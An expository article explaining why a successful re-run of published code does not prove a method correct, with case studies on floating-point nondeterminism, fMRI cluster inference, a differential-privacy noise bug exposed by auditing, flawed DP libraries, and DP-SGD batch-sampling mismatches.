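# Reproducibility and correctness: why a published method can be re-run successfully and still violate its own assumptions

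## What a successful re-run shows and what it leaves unchecked

Reproducibility, in computational research, is the ability of a second team to obtain a study's reported results from the study's own data and code. Reproducing the results does not establish that the method is correct. A paper in machine learning or statistics usually reports scores and also claims that the method has some property, such as that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its training data, or that a program draws samples from the stated distribution. A re-run can reproduce the scores exactly even if the method lacks the claimed property.

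The modern concern with reproducibility owes much to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students to prepare their theses so that colleagues could rebuild the figures with a single command (Barba 2018, *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*). In 1992 Claerbout and a co-author wrote that judging the reproducibility of computational work no longer takes an expert and that "a clerk can do it" (quoted in Plesser 2018, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*). They were right that a clerk can check whether two sets of numbers match, but a clerk cannot tell whether a proof applies to the program that produced them.

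### Re-runs, reimplementations and property tests

A *re-run* executes the authors' own code on their data to see whether it reproduces the reported numbers. A *reimplementation* is new code that other people write from the paper's description, sometimes with access to the original code. The *claimed property* is what the authors say the method guarantees or computes, as distinct from its scores. A *property test* checks for that property directly.

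Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, use a ten-line program to simulate a random walk that starts at zero and takes ten steps, each up or down by one with equal chance. The random number generator starts from a fixed number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same walk. With seed 439, in the Python versions current at the time, all ten steps go up, which happens in a fair walk once in 1,024 runs on average. Anyone who re-runs the program with that seed will see the same steady climb and may well conclude that the process drifts upward. A property test would run the program under many seeds and count the steps in each direction.

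The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have obtained again. Under the current definition in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "Results Reproduced" requires a different team to obtain the published result with the same experimental setup, which in computational work means a re-run with the authors' artifacts (code and data). "Results Replicated" requires artifacts that the second team developed completely independently.

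Fields have used "reproducing" and "replicating" in opposite senses. Barba found that one large group of authors calls re-running the same code on the same data "reproducing", while another calls it "replicating". ACM also called it "replicating" until 2020, when it swapped its two definitions to match other sciences.

### From the claim down to the arithmetic

Several steps connect a claimed property to a printed number, and each can fail on its own. For example, suppose an unknown proportion π of a large raven population is black and the rest is white. A biologist samples n ravens, finds b black ones and reports b/n as an estimate of π.

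1. The claimed property is that the estimate is right on average: over many samples, the mean of b/n equals π.
2. The assumptions are the conditions under which the argument for that property holds. Each sampled raven must be black with probability π, and the observer must never mistake its color. The expected value of b is then nπ, so the expected value of b/n is π.
3. The described algorithm is the recipe in the paper: count the black ravens and divide by the sample size.
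4. The code is the program that reads the data file, counts and divides.
5. The executed arithmetic is the division as the processor carries it out, to a limited number of digits.

The proof in the second item concerns the recipe in the third. It applies to the program only if the code follows the recipe, and to the printed number only if the arithmetic stays close enough to the mathematics. *Is a model equivalent to its computer implementation?* (Hiesmayr and Hütt, 2024) lists places where a mathematical model and its program differ, including the starting values, the rule for breaking ties, the order of updates and the quality of the random numbers. A meaningful conflict between the method in the paper and the behavior of the code is called a *paper-code discrepancy*.

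A re-run repeats the last two links and compares only the final numbers. If the biologist sampled beside a roost that black ravens favor, the bias is already in the data file, and a re-run returns the same inflated proportion. If the program skips the last line of the file, the second team's copy skips it too. A re-run reproduces the effects of any fault that stays fixed between the two executions. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes in a footnote that if the source code contains a mistake, the re-run results will be "consistent but still incorrect". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) rejects the re-run as a definition of reproducibility because even code with outright bugs would pass.

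A successful re-run by outsiders rules out a mistyped table, a missing file and a result that the released code never produced. The original team can't convincingly rule out any of these by repeating its own work. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) therefore seem slightly too harsh when they argue, in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, that outsiders who execute the code again without examining whether it is correct add no material trust beyond what the original team gets by repeating its own work. But a re-run is evidence about where the numbers came from. Showing that the method has the property claimed for it takes a different kind of evidence.

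The larger benefit comes from having the code, since people can then read it. The position paper *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) treats this as a separate purpose of releasing code, because readers need the code to check that the program does what the paper describes. *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (Leek and Peng, 2015) compares reproducibility to quicker diagnosis of a disease, because it brings flawed analyses to light sooner but doesn't stop researchers from producing them.

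Reimplementation replaces the fourth link, and often the fifth. Hiesmayr and Hütt favor it for that reason. When everyone downloads the same program, they also get one programmer's mistakes and unstated choices, but independent programs are unlikely to share them all. David Donoho, a Stanford statistician who took up Claerbout's methods, and his colleagues objected, as Barba reports, that if the new numbers don't match, nobody can find out why without comparing both sets of code and data in detail. So a reimplementation still needs the original code and data. It also inherits everything above the code, so a team that faithfully programs a method whose assumptions fail will get the same wrong answer.

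### An estimator that never varies

Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018), in *Openness and Reproducibility*, use the ravens to separate reproducibility from truth. They keep the sampling as before but replace the estimate b/n with

π̂ = 1/2.

An estimator that always returns one half does not use the observations. Every laboratory that applies it will report the same value for any sample, so the results will agree perfectly, but they will be wrong unless the population happens to be evenly split. The paper concludes, "Perfectly reproducible results may not be true."

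Agreement between repeated experiments can be a misleading measure of a method's quality. Suppose the true proportion is 0.8. The constant estimator, which always returns 0.5, is wrong by 0.3 however large the sample. The ordinary estimate b/n varies around the true value with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 0.04 for a hundred birds. Even with only ten birds, it equals exactly 0.8 in about 30% of samples. Yet scoring the two methods by how often repeated experiments return an identical value would favor the useless constant estimator. Poldrack, Gorgolewski and Varoquaux (2018) give the same example in *Computational and informatics advances for reproducible data analysis in neuroimaging*, noting that an analyst could set every result to a constant and have a highly reproducible but invalid workflow. They call reproducibility "orthogonal" to validity.

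No one would knowingly publish such an estimator, and Baumgaertner and colleagues concede that the example is contrived. In their more realistic version, a complicated algorithm has an unintended error in its code, and two laboratories that share the code can confirm each other's results because the same error biases both. This can happen even if the second laboratory catches its own ravens, which most scientists would regard as a much stronger check than running old code on old data. The agreement would still provide no information about the birds, because agreement between two teams is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed.

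A property test exposes the constant estimator immediately. The test simulates a flock in which 80% of the birds are black, applies the estimator, and compares the estimate with 80%.

### Correct methods whose numbers do not come back

A correct method can also return different digits when it is re-run. Benureau and Rougier ran the random walk program with the seed fixed at 1, and it ended at −2 under Python 2.7 to 3.2 and at 0 under Python 3.3 to 3.6. Both walks are valid, and they differ because Python's developers changed how the language draws random choices.

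A less visible cause is rounding. Computers do most numerical work in *floating-point arithmetic*, a binary form of scientific notation in which each number has a sign, a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. When an exact result needs more digits than the format has, the processor rounds it. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, or roughly seven decimal ones. The gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers therefore grows with their size, reaching 8 around 100,000,000.

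Now add three numbers, 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, in two ways:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

The bracket in the second line should come to −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number. The nearest numbers it can represent are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the processor rounds to the first and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that moving the brackets in a sum can change the result, unlike in ordinary algebra.

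Large neural networks often run in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time but round far more coarsely. The table shows how three formats divide their bits. Each uses one bit for the sign. The last column gives the stored value of 1.00012, taken from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
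| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 1.00012004… |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit "brain float" (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 1.0 |

In BF16 even 256 + 1 gives 256.

The order of addition varies in practice because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, split a long sum into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and then combine the results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example using four positive numbers and their negatives, whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

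In language models, the order in which numbers are added depends on the set-up. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines reject the explanation that the order varies by chance with which part of the chip finishes first, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same GPU, gave identical bits each time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single device usually repeats its results, but two generations of GPU may add in different orders.

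These differences start in the last digits but can lead to different text, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each choice affects everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran models under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and involves no random draw. They used twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example, the answers from two BF16 runs matched up to a single word and differed from there on. At that word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

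For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of thirty competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve BF16 set-ups and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. With so few problems, each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

A re-run of some computations need not match the original bit for bit. The National Academies expect identical numbers in most cases but accept a range of variation in others, such as when parallel processors average in different orders, provided that researchers first understand the numerical causes. But a tolerance wide enough to allow harmless rounding differences can also hide the effect of a small bug, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*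 (2024) warns that variation between runs can seriously hamper correctness testing.

### Brain imaging: a wrong assumption in standard software

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. Neuroscientists often test clusters of voxels for activity. The software marks every voxel whose statistic passes a first threshold, joins neighboring marked voxels, and tests whether each cluster is larger than noise alone would produce. If there is no real effect anywhere, at most 5% of analyses are supposed to report one or more significant clusters.

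Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested that property directly on the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took resting scans of 396 healthy people, analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, and drew random groups of 20 or 40. No real task effect or group difference existed, so any significant cluster was a false positive. They ran a thousand random analyses for each combination of settings, about 1.9 million in all. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, the share of analyses with a false positive reached 60%. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered three million analyses and reached the same conclusion about clusters.

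To calculate how large a cluster noise can produce, the standard method wrongly assumes that the correlation between noise at two points falls with their distance d as a squared exponential, proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). In the reference curve that Eklund and colleagues drew, with σ = 5 mm, the correlation is about 0.14 at 10 mm and almost zero at 20 mm. The correlation they measured had a much longer tail. Noise in distant voxels therefore rises and falls together more than the formula predicts, and large clusters arise by chance more often. The problem is worst with a low first threshold, which produces large clusters. The method also assumes that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) report in *Cluster failure revisited* that it is not.

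Re-running an affected study would not have revealed the problem, because the same package applied to the same scans would return the same clusters with the same p-values. Switching packages would not have been a reliable safeguard either, since their cluster tests shared the assumption about the shape of the correlation. A permutation test worked better. It shuffles the group labels many times and records the largest cluster from each shuffle, so the threshold for cluster size comes from the noise in the scans themselves. This held the error rate at about 5% when comparing two groups. It sometimes failed for tests on a single group, because that version flips the signs of the data and relies on its own assumption that the errors are symmetric.

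The amount of published work this spoiled is less clear than the first headlines suggested. The 2016 article implied that some 40,000 fMRI studies were in doubt. Nichols withdrew that implication in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) and roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. He added that a strong effect in one of those papers would probably survive a corrected analysis, while a weak one might be noise. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the study, objects that the method fails only with a low first threshold and that specialists already knew this. The objection is fair for the worst figures, but Nichols reports that even at the stricter threshold of p = 0.001, the error rate was almost always above 5%, though much closer to it. AFNI's developers have since added an option with a long-tailed correlation,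 and users of all three packages can now run permutation tests.

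## Private training with too little noise: the Backpropagation Clipping code

Backpropagation Clipping is a method for training neural networks on private data. Its error was in the program, not in the statistical method as in the brain-imaging case. The code added 4,096 times less noise than the published proof requires. Anyone who re-ran it got a highly accurate model with a strong but false privacy guarantee.

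### Differential privacy

A trained model can leak its training data. An outsider may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, and sometimes can extract the record itself. Differential privacy limits such leaks by making the training random and capping how much one record can change the odds of any result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

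Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The first parameter, ε (epsilon), caps the ratio between the two probabilities at e^ε. The second, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the cap fails. With ε = 0.21, the cap is about 1.23, so a person's presence in the data can make any outcome at most 23% more likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the cap is about 22,000, which gives very little protection.

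The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighboring datasets and compares probabilities over many runs, so neither a single trained model nor its accuracy can show whether the training algorithm is private.

### Clipping and noise

The *sensitivity* of a computation is the largest change that one record can make to its result. A count of patients has a sensitivity of 1, because one more patient raises it by 1. Adding random noise with a scale well above the sensitivity hides whether any one record was in the data.

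Neural networks learn from gradients. For a batch of examples, the program calculates how to adjust each parameter so that the loss, a measure of the model's error, goes down, and then takes a small step in that direction. One odd example can have an enormous gradient, so the sensitivity has no natural limit. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard method of private training, imposes one:

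1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip it: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients. One extra example can now move the sum by at most C.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation σ set in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

A separate calculation, the privacy accounting, combines the privacy loss from all the steps into one ε for a chosen δ. The result depends partly on how the program draws its batches. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

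Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, moved the clipping inside the calculation of the gradient. In a fully connected layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal from the next layer. The method clips each example's input to length C₁ and its error signal to length C₂, so the gradient has length at most C₁C₂. The program uses this limit as the layer's sensitivity and scales the layer's noise to it. Convolutional layers, which process images, need a different measure of length for the error signal but have the same limit.

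On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the paper reported 98.7% accuracy with ε = 0.07. The best earlier result for DP-SGD was 98.1% with ε = 2.93. Stevens and colleagues plausibly explained the improvement by saying that their best settings reduced each layer's sensitivity to 0.01, roughly a hundred times below the usual clipping limits, so the model needed far less noise.

### The re-run and the audit

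In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) ran the official code with the paper's most accurate MNIST settings: 25 passes through the data, batches of 4,096, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01. The re-run succeeded, producing models with 98.9% accuracy, give or take 0.1 points, and a claimed guarantee of (0.21, 0.00001).

But the 0.21 is calculated from the chosen settings, not measured. In the accounting that Stevens and colleagues use, adding noise of standard deviation σ to a result with sensitivity Δ gives a privacy loss of ρ = Δ²/2σ². These losses add up over layers and passes, and the total ρ converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). The re-run set ρ to 0.00001 for each addition of noise. With four trainable layers and 25 passes, the total is 0.001, which converts to an ε of about 0.216. The program chooses σ to meet the target ρ, so it computes the same ε whether or not its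 value for Δ is correct.

A *privacy audit* tests the guarantee by attacking it. Tramèr and colleagues used the 60,000 MNIST training images as D and made D′ by adding one image, a digit with a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on each dataset and computed each model's loss on the added image. If the loss was below 2.64, they guessed that the model had trained on that image. They had chosen the image and the threshold using other models, which they excluded from the final count to keep it fair.

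The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image (true positives) and for 174 of those that had not (false positives). If ε were 0.21, 174 false positives in 100,000 would allow at most about 216 true positives.

The lower limit on ε follows from the definition. Let S be the set of models whose loss on the added image is below 2.64. The probability of S is the true positive rate (TPR) for training with the image and the false positive rate (FPR) for training without it, so

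TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The observed rates would give 3.34, but part of that could be luck. In the extreme case, an attack with one true positive and no false positives would seem to prove that ε is infinite. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced each rate with a cautious bound, using the Clopper–Pearson method for calculating confidence limits on a proportion. The true positive rate was almost certainly above 0.04491 and the false positive rate almost certainly below 0.00274, so

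ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.39 > 2.79.

The chance of being wrong about this is below one in ten billion, and 2.79 is more than ten times the claimed value.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits a different private algorithm. It also derives a limit from the opposite guess, that the record was absent, and keeps the larger of the two limits. Here the second limit would be only about 0.04, because the attack failed to recognize 95% of the models that had trained on the image. An attack that misses nearly all such models can still refute a guarantee, provided that it rarely raises a false alarm.

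The whole test took about 50 hours on eight GPUs. Tramèr and colleagues note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence.

### The batch size, counted twice

The audit showed that something was wrong, and Tramèr and colleagues then found the cause by reading the code. The program used a standard loss function that averages over the batch, so each example's error signal had already been divided by the batch size, 4,096, before the program clipped it to C₂ = 0.01. One example could therefore still contribute up to C₁C₂ = 0.01 to a layer's gradient, as the paper states. But the code set the sensitivity to C₁C₂ divided by the batch size, or about 0.0000024, which would have been correct if the clipping had come before the averaging.

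With the right sensitivity, the formula for ρ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2.24 in each coordinate, but the noise the code added had a standard deviation of about 0.00055. With that little noise, the paper's privacy theorem gives an ε above 17,000, which is no guarantee at all. The true ε is between the audit's 2.79 and that figure.

The paper's notation made the mistake easy to make. Its pseudocode for ordinary DP-SGD processes the examples one by one and shows the division by the batch size, but its pseudocode for the new method works on the whole batch and hides the averaging inside the loss function. Tramèr and colleagues, who knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar mistakes, recommend that pseudocode spell out any operation on individual examples.

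A one-line check exposes the bug without any attack. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. If one example can contribute at most s, the gradient g of a batch of |B| examples must satisfy

‖g‖ ≤ |B| · s.

With the code's value of s, no layer's gradient should be longer than 0.01, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the original program produced longer ones. With s = C₁C₂, the limit is about 41, and the program's gradients stay within it.

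Backpropagation Clipping is significantly less accurate with the amount of noise its theory requires, Tramèr and colleagues report. Its authors acknowledged the error and began raising the noise to that level. Much of the advance over earlier work had come from adding too little noise. The bug raised the accuracy that a re-run checks, so a successful re-run could only make the method look better. A reimplementation that followed the paper's stated sensitivity would probably have fallen well short of 98%, and the mismatch might have led someone to the bug. Tramèr and colleagues also credit the authors for releasing their code, without which the analysis would have been much harder.

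### Weak and strong audits

An audit can refute a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighboring datasets and every possible attack, and an audit tries only a few of each. Tramèr and colleagues say that if their chosen image had not revealed a leak, this would not have confirmed the model's privacy. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, go too far when they write that an audit that finds no violation assures programmers and clients, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. The confidence level accounts only for chance in the auditor's runs, so an attack the auditor didn't try could still reveal a violation.

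Passing an audit is stronger evidence of privacy when the attack is stronger. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained models with a proven ε of 8 on small color photographs. An attacker who saw only the finished models could demonstrate an ε of about 1.6. A program that used the same noise but claimed an ε of 2 would have passed that audit.

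Their stronger audit lets the attacker insert a gradient of their choosing and see every noisy update, both of which the standard theory of DP-SGD allows. Violations of a guarantee with a tiny δ show up mainly in very rare outcomes, which a general-purpose audit has to observe directly. Because the new audit uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian, it can estimate the probability of rare outcomes from common ones. In one test, the general method needed 100 million observations to get close to the true ε, while the new one needed 1,000.

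Nasr and colleagues then planted three bugs in a DP-SGD program with a claimed ε of 1.27 and compared their audit with earlier methods.

- The first program averaged the gradients before clipping them. One example with a huge gradient can then swing the whole average, so its influence is as large as the clipping limit allows instead of a small fraction of it. Every audit found a violation, but the older ones put ε somewhere below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The new audit put it above 35.
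- The second program drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds. Two of the older methods missed this completely. The bug is less contrived than it looks, since an official example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, once reused a random seed in a similar way.
- The third program added too little noise, the same kind of error as in Backpropagation Clipping but much milder. The new audit caught it when the true ε was 1.57. None of the older methods had caught it even at 2.17.

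The older audits could therefore detect an error by a factor of 4,096 but not one that slightly less than doubled ε. The stronger audit examined single training steps with the inserted gradient always present, so it would probably miss a mistake in how the program selects its batches. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that no audit of DP-SGD yet combines low computation, a close estimate of the true leakage, and the ability to test the complete program without altering it.

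### Bugs in privacy libraries

Most developers take their noise and accounting code from a library. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited twelve open-source Python libraries with a method they call grey-box auditing, which looks inside the program.

The auditors run the program on a dataset D and record every call to a function that adds noise, including its input, declared sensitivity and output. Then they run it again on a neighboring dataset D′ with the same random numbers, and force each noise function to return the output it gave the first time. Since private data should influence the rest of the program only through those outputs, everything else must now come out the same. If the second run takes a different branch, private data has affected the program without noise being added. The auditors also compare the inputs of each noise function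 across the two runs. In their example, a program doubles a count but declares a sensitivity of 1. With three records in D and four in D′, the inputs are 6 and 8, and their difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity. The auditors test noise functions they don't trust separately, by drawing many samples from each one and estimating its leakage.

In principle, this comparison would have caught the Backpropagation Clipping bug with two training runs instead of a thousand, because the extra image would have changed a layer's gradient by much more than 0.0000024.

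Eight of the twelve libraries had faults:

| Library | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes outliers from the data, then computes covariances from the original data |
| Diffprivlib (IBM) | Linear regression sets its sensitivity from a feature's lower bound and ignores the upper one; logistic regression reads the list of classes from the private data |
| Private-PGM | One algorithm declares too low a sensitivity |
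| Synthcity | The noise can shrink to zero; a private value without noise decides a branch |
| MOSTLY AI | Two steps each spend the privacy budget, but the accounts show one; raw data decides which steps run |
| dpmm | Two algorithms take the range of values from the private data |
| Opacus (Meta) | Uses the private size of the dataset to scale the gradient |
| SmartNoise SQL | A wrong formula overstates the privacy loss |

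Cebere and colleagues count 13 privacy violations, but their summary of results marks only 12 faults. One of those, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the accounting too cautious and leaks nothing, which leaves 11 clear leaks. There may well be others, since the team generally stopped auditing an implementation after finding a bug. The faults vary widely in severity. Synthcity can release a value with no noise at all, while the MOSTLY AI accounting error at worst doubles ε. A rewrite introduced the Private-PGM error; the original research code had the correct sensitivity.

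The Opacus fault also involves the batch size. DP-SGD's proof covers the noisy sum of gradients. Dividing that sum by a number fixed in advance is harmless, but Opacus divides it by an expected batch size calculated from the size of the dataset, so an extra record makes the noise slightly narrower. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that an attacker can exploit this in a large model, because every parameter provides another sample of the noise from which to measure its width. They audited single training steps of four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis permits.

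These audits compared datasets of four and five examples, where the extra record makes the noise a fifth narrower. The effect is much smaller with datasets of realistic size. Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantees of three of the methods remain noticeably weaker than claimed even with 60,000 examples, but they could not run their audit at that scale. An earlier audit of Opacus, cited by Wang and colleagues, measured a leakage of about 2.5 on small datasets where the library's accounting gave 1.2, and found no such gap on large ones. Cebere and colleagues recommend that users state the size of the dataset themselves or, if it isn't public, use some of the privacy budget to release it.

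Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, Jax-Privacy and Google's differential privacy library that they tested, and they advise developers to build on vetted systems such as OpenDP. Eight months later, *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler* (2026) reported a fault in one of OpenDP's noise functions. A bug in an outside library for exact fractions had distorted the noise, and the measured privacy loss appeared to exceed the limit set by ε. The earlier audit of OpenDP had covered two algorithms for generating synthetic data, and the basic record-and-replay method does not check the noise functions. OpenDP has since corrected the fault.

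A mathematical proof about the program itself could rule out such faults. According to Cebere and colleagues, few developers use the existing proof tools because they usually require rewriting the code in a specialized language. Most of these tools also treat the computer's numbers as exact, but a guarantee proved for real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) extends formal verification to the floating-point code.

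## Privacy guarantees computed for a sampling scheme the code does not use

A private training program can clip its gradients correctly, add the intended noise and still have a published guarantee that does not apply to it. The programs in this section have no bugs, but their published ε was calculated for a different way of picking training batches from the one the code uses.

### Two ways to draw a batch

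Suppose DP-SGD trains on n examples and one epoch, or pass through the data, consists of T batches of about b = n/T examples.

Under *Poisson subsampling*, the program makes a separate random decision for every example and every batch, and includes the example with probability 1/T. Batch sizes therefore vary, and an example can land in several batches or in none. The chance that it misses all T batches is

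(1 − 1/T)^T ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

when T is large. It lands in exactly one batch with about the same probability, and in two or more with probability 0.26.

Under *shuffling*, the program puts the dataset in random order and splits it into T batches of exactly b examples. Every example appears in exactly one batch, so the chance that an example is left out of every batch is zero.

### How random inclusion hides an example

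Random inclusion strengthens privacy because most updates contain no trace of any given example. Suppose that a training step would have a privacy loss of ε, with δ = 0, if the example always took part. Let p₀ be the probability of some outcome when the example is out of the batch and p₁ the probability when it is in, so that p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀. If the example joins with probability q, the outcome has probability

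(1 − q)p₀ + q·p₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · p₀.

The privacy loss of the step therefore falls from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and q = 1/100, it falls from 1 to about 0.017. Gaussian noise needs a positive δ and a longer calculation, but subsampling reduces the loss for the same reason. Researchers call this reduction amplification by subsampling.

The usual privacy accountants, the programs that combine the privacy losses of all the training steps, assume that each batch is a fresh draw and that examples are included in it independently of one another. Shuffling violates both assumptions. An example that was in the third batch cannot be in the fourth. Each batch also has a fixed size, so including one example keeps another out, and the gradients of the other examples can then reveal which batch contains it.

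Shuffling is never less private than taking the data in a fixed order, but nobody has an exact formula for how much it helps. The general bounds are often too loose to show any benefit in DP-SGD.

### Why programs shuffle

Deep-learning software is built around shuffled batches of equal size. Poisson subsampling needs access to arbitrary records, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, but libraries such as JAX compile the training step for one input size and recompile it when the size changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed sizes. *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-sampled DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (2024) describes these obstacles for datasets with hundreds of millions of examples.

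The mismatch goes back to the 2016 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues that introduced DP-SGD. They wrote that in practice they shuffled the examples and split them into groups, but that they assumed each example was picked independently "for ease of analysis". Others adopted both the shuffling and the formula that assumed independent picking. A 2023 survey by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues called this practice "common, though inaccurate". TensorFlow Privacy, a widely used library, includes a reminder that its calculation assumes Poisson subsampling. Opacus is unusual in offering Poisson subsampling.

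Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, point out that two papers on faster clipping methods never mention Poisson subsampling, although the privacy accounting depends on it.

A re-run cannot expose the problem, because the privacy accountant takes no input from the code that loads the data. It would return the same ε even if the program read the file in the same order every time. Someone who compares the data loader with the accountant's assumptions can find the mismatch in minutes, but it was harder to determine whether the mismatch mattered.

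### The gap in a simplified mechanism

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that this mismatch can matter a great deal. They analyzed a simpler procedure that contains DP-SGD as a special case. At each step, a function assigns every example a vector of length at most 1. The procedure adds up the vectors in the batch, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and publishes the total. The function may depend on the totals published so far. In DP-SGD, the vector is the example's clipped gradient, measured in units of the clipping limit.

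Removing a record would leave one shuffled batch short, so the comparison is between datasets in which one record is either real or a blank that contributes zero. Two such datasets demonstrate the gap. All their records are −1 except the last, which is +1 in the first dataset and blank in the second.

Before noise is added, a shuffled batch without the last record totals −b. The batch that holds it totals −b + 2 if the record is real and −b + 1 if it is blank. When the attacker adds b to every total, the results are all zeros except for a single 2 if the record is real or a single 1 if it is blank. A blank record still changes the total because it takes a place that a −1 would have filled.

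The table gives some of the results for one epoch.

| Noise σ | Batches T | δ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | at most 0.61 | at least 6.53 |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | below 0.092 | above 0.83 |
| 1.3 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, taking the data in a fixed order would give an ε of about 11.00, so shuffling provided almost no protection.

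The auditors' formula, ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR), reproduces the first row by hand. Let the attacker guess that the record is real whenever any total exceeds 4.25. If the record is real, the noise must lift the 2 by 4.5 standard deviations, which has probability 3.40 × 10⁻⁶. If it is blank, the noise must lift the 1 by 6.5 standard deviations, which has probability 4.02 × 10⁻¹¹. The zeros would need 8.5 standard deviations, and even 9,999 of them raise the false positive rate only to 4.03 × 10⁻¹¹. Hence

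ε ≥ ln((3.40 − 1.00) × 10⁻⁶ / (4.03 × 10⁻¹¹)) ≈ 10.99.

Under Poisson subsampling, the other records reveal nothing about the last one, so they may as well all be zero. Without the last record, every total is then 0 before the noise. With it, one total on average is 1. Set the threshold at 3.25, which is again 4.5 standard deviations above the signal and 6.5 above its absence. A false alarm can now come from any of the 10,000 batches, so its probability is 10,000 times higher, at 4.02 × 10⁻⁷. The true positive rate, which includes these accidental alarms, is 3.80 × 10⁻⁶, and

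ε ≥ ln((3.80 − 1.00) × 10⁻⁶ / (4.02 × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 1.94.

This is just under the accountant's upper limit of 1.96. When a record could be in any of 10,000 batches, ε is lower by about 9, but with this dataset, shuffling loses nearly all of that reduction.

The fixed batch size causes the leak. Drawing every batch independently but with a fixed number of examples has a similar weakness, as Christian Lebeda and colleagues found at about the same time.

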